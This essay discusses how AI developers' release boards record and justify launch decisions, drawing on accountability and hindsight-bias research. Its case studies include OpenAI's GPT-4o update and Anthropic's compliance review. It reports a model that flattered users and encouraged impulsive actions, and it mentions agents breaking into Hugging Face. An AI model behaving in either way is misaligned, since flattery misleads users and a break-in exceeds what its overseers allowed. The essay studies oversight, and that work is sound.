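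Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have felt very accountable. Participants explained only 20 of 250 judgements, never met the person who would read the explanations, and already earned money for accuracy. A board that knows months in advance that a regulator will question it may behave differently.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability did not make judgements more accurate. It improved a different aspect of how people used probabilities in each of two experiments, but it also led them to consider irrelevant information more often. Other researchers found clearer benefits, but mostly by comparing process accountability with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because outcome accountability makes judgement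 worse. If so, a developer might gain more by removing bonuses tied to a launch than by writing a longer record.

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify a decision is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of the requirement before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know their audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and the process than about a particular result. Hardly any of these conditions are met when a board writes its reasons for a chief executive who has already announced the launch date.

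Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger showed in 1989 that people who had to justify a view on a controversial issue after stating it spent more effort defending it and less considering other views. Accountability can also make a group more divided. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, describes "policy bolstering", in which people who have to justify themselves fall back on their own colleagues' preferred way of making decisions. At an advertising agency, researchers favour numbers and the creative department favours empathy and personal judgement. On a release board, the head of security might insist on exploit rates while the product lead cites enthusiastic users.

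Asking for reasons can make a judgement worse. In 1991 Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with those of expert tasters than the ratings of students who did no analysis, perhaps because the first group concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words. Release decisions are not matters of taste, but some of the evidence for them may rest on similar impressions. An experienced tester can sense that a model is behaving strangely before being able to say how. A good form would let the tester record that impression without a reason, so that the warning isn't lost.

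### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Suppose that on 10 August an employee of one of the 40 firms uses Model K to attack a hospital. Newspapers would report that the filter had run for only two weeks before the release, and many readers would conclude that the danger had been obvious. Their conclusion might reflect hindsight bias, which leads people who know what happened to exaggerate how predictable it was, or outcome bias, which leads them to judge the quality of a decision by its result.

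Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had read how the war ended thought that outcome had been more likely than other readers did, and believed they would have expected it even without being told. Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. Students thought worse of a medical decision if it turned out badly, even though they knew they had all the information available to the decision-maker.

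A dated record helps with hindsight bias because it preserves what the board believed. Model K's board wrote on 3 June that the safeguards had a one-in-five chance of failing, so nobody could fairly claim that it had ignored the possibility. A summer without incidents would not prove the board right either. A record helps less with outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had the equivalent of a complete record, and the outcome still influenced them.

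Reviewers therefore need a procedure as well as a record. They could assess the record before they learn how the release turned out, which is impractical for a famous incident but possible for many smaller decisions. They could also write down why the release might have turned out differently. In 1988 Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they had to list a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. However, they wrote those reasons themselves, so the experiment does not establish that reading somebody else's reasons has the same effect.

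Medicine also provides some evidence on how dated records work outside the laboratory. Researchers register a clinical trial in advance, stating the main outcome they will measure, so that they cannot quietly switch to a more favourable one. Brandes cites a study by Mathieu and colleagues in which 31 per cent of adequately registered trials had discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes. The COMPare project found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of 67 trials from five leading journals.

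Registration did not prevent these changes, but it let outsiders discover them by comparing the two versions. The outsiders still had to decide whether the differences mattered. Brandes notes that a change may be harmless, and that reviewers in his earlier work did not agree on which changes deserved priority. A developer that published a limit of 2 per cent on exploits in June would let outsiders make the same kind of comparison, and might face an argument in September about whether a new way of counting exploits was a real change.

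### Learning from recorded forecasts

People learn from their forecasts only if they find out whether the forecasts were right. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that gave 12 people feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks of the same form on other subjects.

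The bug experiments also show how much people can improve from feedback without written reasons. In the first experiment, both groups learned from seeing the right answer 250 times. During training, the average error fell from 10.4 to 5.5 among people who had to explain themselves and from 9.5 to 5.1 among those who did not.

No developer makes 250 comparable releases. Suppose a board makes ten and gives each an 80 per cent chance that the safeguards will hold, when the true chance is 60 per cent. There is still about a 17 per cent chance that they will hold in eight or more releases, making the board look well calibrated. If the true chance is 80 per cent, there is about a 12 per cent chance that they will hold in six or fewer, making the board look overconfident. Some misuse also goes undetected, so the board may not know how often the safeguards held.

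The board could learn faster from smaller forecasts that it can check within weeks. Before the summer test of Model K, for example, each member could predict whether the outside testers would find a repeatable way round the filter. Given the chances the board assumed for that test (10 per cent if the safeguards would hold, 90 per cent if they would fail), someone who gives the safeguards a probability of 0.8 should predict a successful attack with probability

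0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

At 0.9, the dissenters' forecast probability that the attack succeeds is 0.18. If the attack succeeds, the squared error is 0.55 for the majority and 0.67 for the dissenters. If it fails, the squared error is 0.07 for the majority and 0.03 for the dissenters. One test cannot establish who judges better, but the average error over fifty such forecasts would be informative.

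Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result also suggests that a board that becomes good at predicting what hired testers will find may remain poor at predicting what criminals will do. Written reasons could help because they let the board work out why a forecast was wrong. For example, if misuse occurs although nobody has broken the filter, the fault may lie in the monitoring or in how the company vetted its customers. This advantage is plausible, but neither the training programme nor the bug experiments tested it.

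### How staff respond to record-keeping

Unlike laboratory participants, who have little motive to falsify their reasons, employees may have several motives to do so. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. The title refers to what happens when an organisation rearranges its work to keep the necessary records, and people then adapt to being recorded.

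When employers began counting entry-card swipes to get staff into the office, some employees swiped in and left again. Amazon then required visits to last at least two hours. A release board could go through the same cycle. If an auditor counts recorded objections, the board can easily produce one trivial objection per meeting.

Of the survey's 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. They mentioned benefits such as better compliance and efficiency, and one wrote that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. Only 15 per cent thought their organisation was failing to record something it should.

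However, 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. Some lacked the technical skills, and others disliked being watched. One respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audits.

Brandes slightly overstates the survey in citing it as evidence that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things people may do, along with adjusting the timing of entries and interpreting events favourably. The story about the audits is the clearest actual case they quote. One account cannot show how common the practice is, but it shows how people could change a file to satisfy an auditor who visits on an announced date. A system that keeps every earlier version would have exposed those changes.

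Records can also have unintended readers. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. A safety researcher who expects a manager to consult the release file at the next pay review has a good reason to soften an objection. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping release records out of performance reviews.

The survey has limits. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform. Most had no more than five years' experience, and they described records of many kinds, including customer details and system logs. Few would have been involved in a decision as consequential as releasing a frontier model.

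### OpenAI and the flattering update

OpenAI has published a detailed account of a release decision it later regretted. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

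OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the update. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these comments, but it gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

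The account covers the two options, the evidence on each side and the reason for the choice. It is more detailed than what OpenAI later offered about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it doesn't identify who made the decision either. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the new one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when the outcome was known, so hindsight may have shaped it. The company says that, looking back, the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". But the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The testers' comments in April were a strong warning if they had complained only about this update, but hardly a warning if they had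 found every earlier one slightly off too. A log of what they said before each launch would settle the question, but the published account does not include one.

The causes are also a little unclear. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a model designer at the company said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the head of model behaviour said the company had not used feedback with enough nuance. These explanations are compatible, but readers had to gather them from a company post, a social media message and a question-and-answer session.

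OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and users like the model;
- to test for sycophancy before deployment;
- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

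The first promise addresses the actual mistake, because the decision-makers had heard the testers' doubts and gone ahead anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record may show that somebody heard an objection without showing that it could have changed anything. To keep the promise, OpenAI would need to give somebody the power to block a popular model on the basis of an impression. OpenAI does not say in its account who that would be.

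In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, which is consistent with the promise. The decision does not prove that OpenAI had learned from the flattering update, because its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer was a more recent and more alarming lesson.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance across a year of decisions rather than a single one. The table lists all four shortfalls from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) page, with the company's explanations and remedies.

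| What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time led to better tests | It extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
| It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy | The new tests were stronger, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed updating | It removed the ambiguity and said it would clarify such points in advance |
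| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step | The internal report disclosed this, and the risk of a serious underestimate was low | It began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned | No available technique could predict this with confidence | It noted the problem in the new policy |

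Anthropic could find these shortfalls, such as a test that was three days late, because the old policy was specific. A similar review would be harder under the policy's current standard of a "strong argument".

Three of the four remedies changed the policy's wording, and only the third clearly changed how staff did the tests. Anthropic may have learned that its rules were badly designed, and a company that keeps a bad deadline just to look strict has learned nothing. Or it may have excused itself by relaxing the rules it had broken. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. Critics would find the first conclusion easier to accept if an outsider had reached it. Deciding between the two interpretations would require knowing whether the longer interval produced better tests. Anthropic expected that it would, but its review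 came too early to check.

The problem of underestimating a model persisted in April 2026, when Anthropic discovered oversights in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The cause may have been quite different from the missing techniques of 2024, and this time the company reported the problem with the release instead of in a full-year review. But 18 months after Anthropic said it would track such gaps, it was still discovering some of them near the end of the process, when that information is least useful to the people who have to decide.
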